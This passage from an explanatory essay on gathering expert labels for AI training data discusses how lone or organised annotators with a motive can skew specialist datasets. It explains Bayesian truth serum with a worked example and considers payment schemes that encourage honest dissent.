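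Specialist projects are much smaller. If 20 psychiatrists wrote all the examples about suicide, including Moreno and three working with Brandt, the view those four put forward would make up 20% of the data, compared with 6% without the three. Preserving dissent is therefore safest when many people contribute independently. A limit on how many examples any one person may write helps for the same reason. It has little effect on a real school of thought, because other members can write the rest. It does restrict a lone contributor with a motive, though an organised group could get round it.

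A model that reports every recorded disagreement would help any campaign that only needs to create doubt, such as the tobacco industry's. To prevent this, a developer has to examine the reasons behind a minority view, which label counts don't record.

### Paying for honest answers

Payment might change the answers themselves. Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so it needs no ground truth. The best-known version is Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many colleagues will give each answer. The scheme rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

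score for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose all the psychiatrists predict that 10% of them will choose the long reply, but 20% do. Those who chose the long reply each score ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.69, and those who chose the short reply each score ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −0.12. Moreno, who chose the long reply, therefore scores higher than the majority, whereas a scheme that rewarded agreement would have penalised her.

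The scheme relies on people's tendency to take their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who really prefers the long reply will usually estimate its popularity higher than other people do, and so should expect the best score from choosing it. In a large group whose members share the same background assumptions, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest.

This scheme doesn't distinguish Moreno from Brandt, because it pays them the same if their answers and predictions match. Brandt may expect to earn slightly more by answering honestly, but his client can easily pay him more than the difference. Ito's work for a similar company has swayed her without her noticing, so she believes her answer and the scheme gives her no reason to change it.

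Such payments could still help Gao, the lawyer who risks losing work if she dissents. A bonus that doesn't depend on agreement would give her a reason to record what she thinks.
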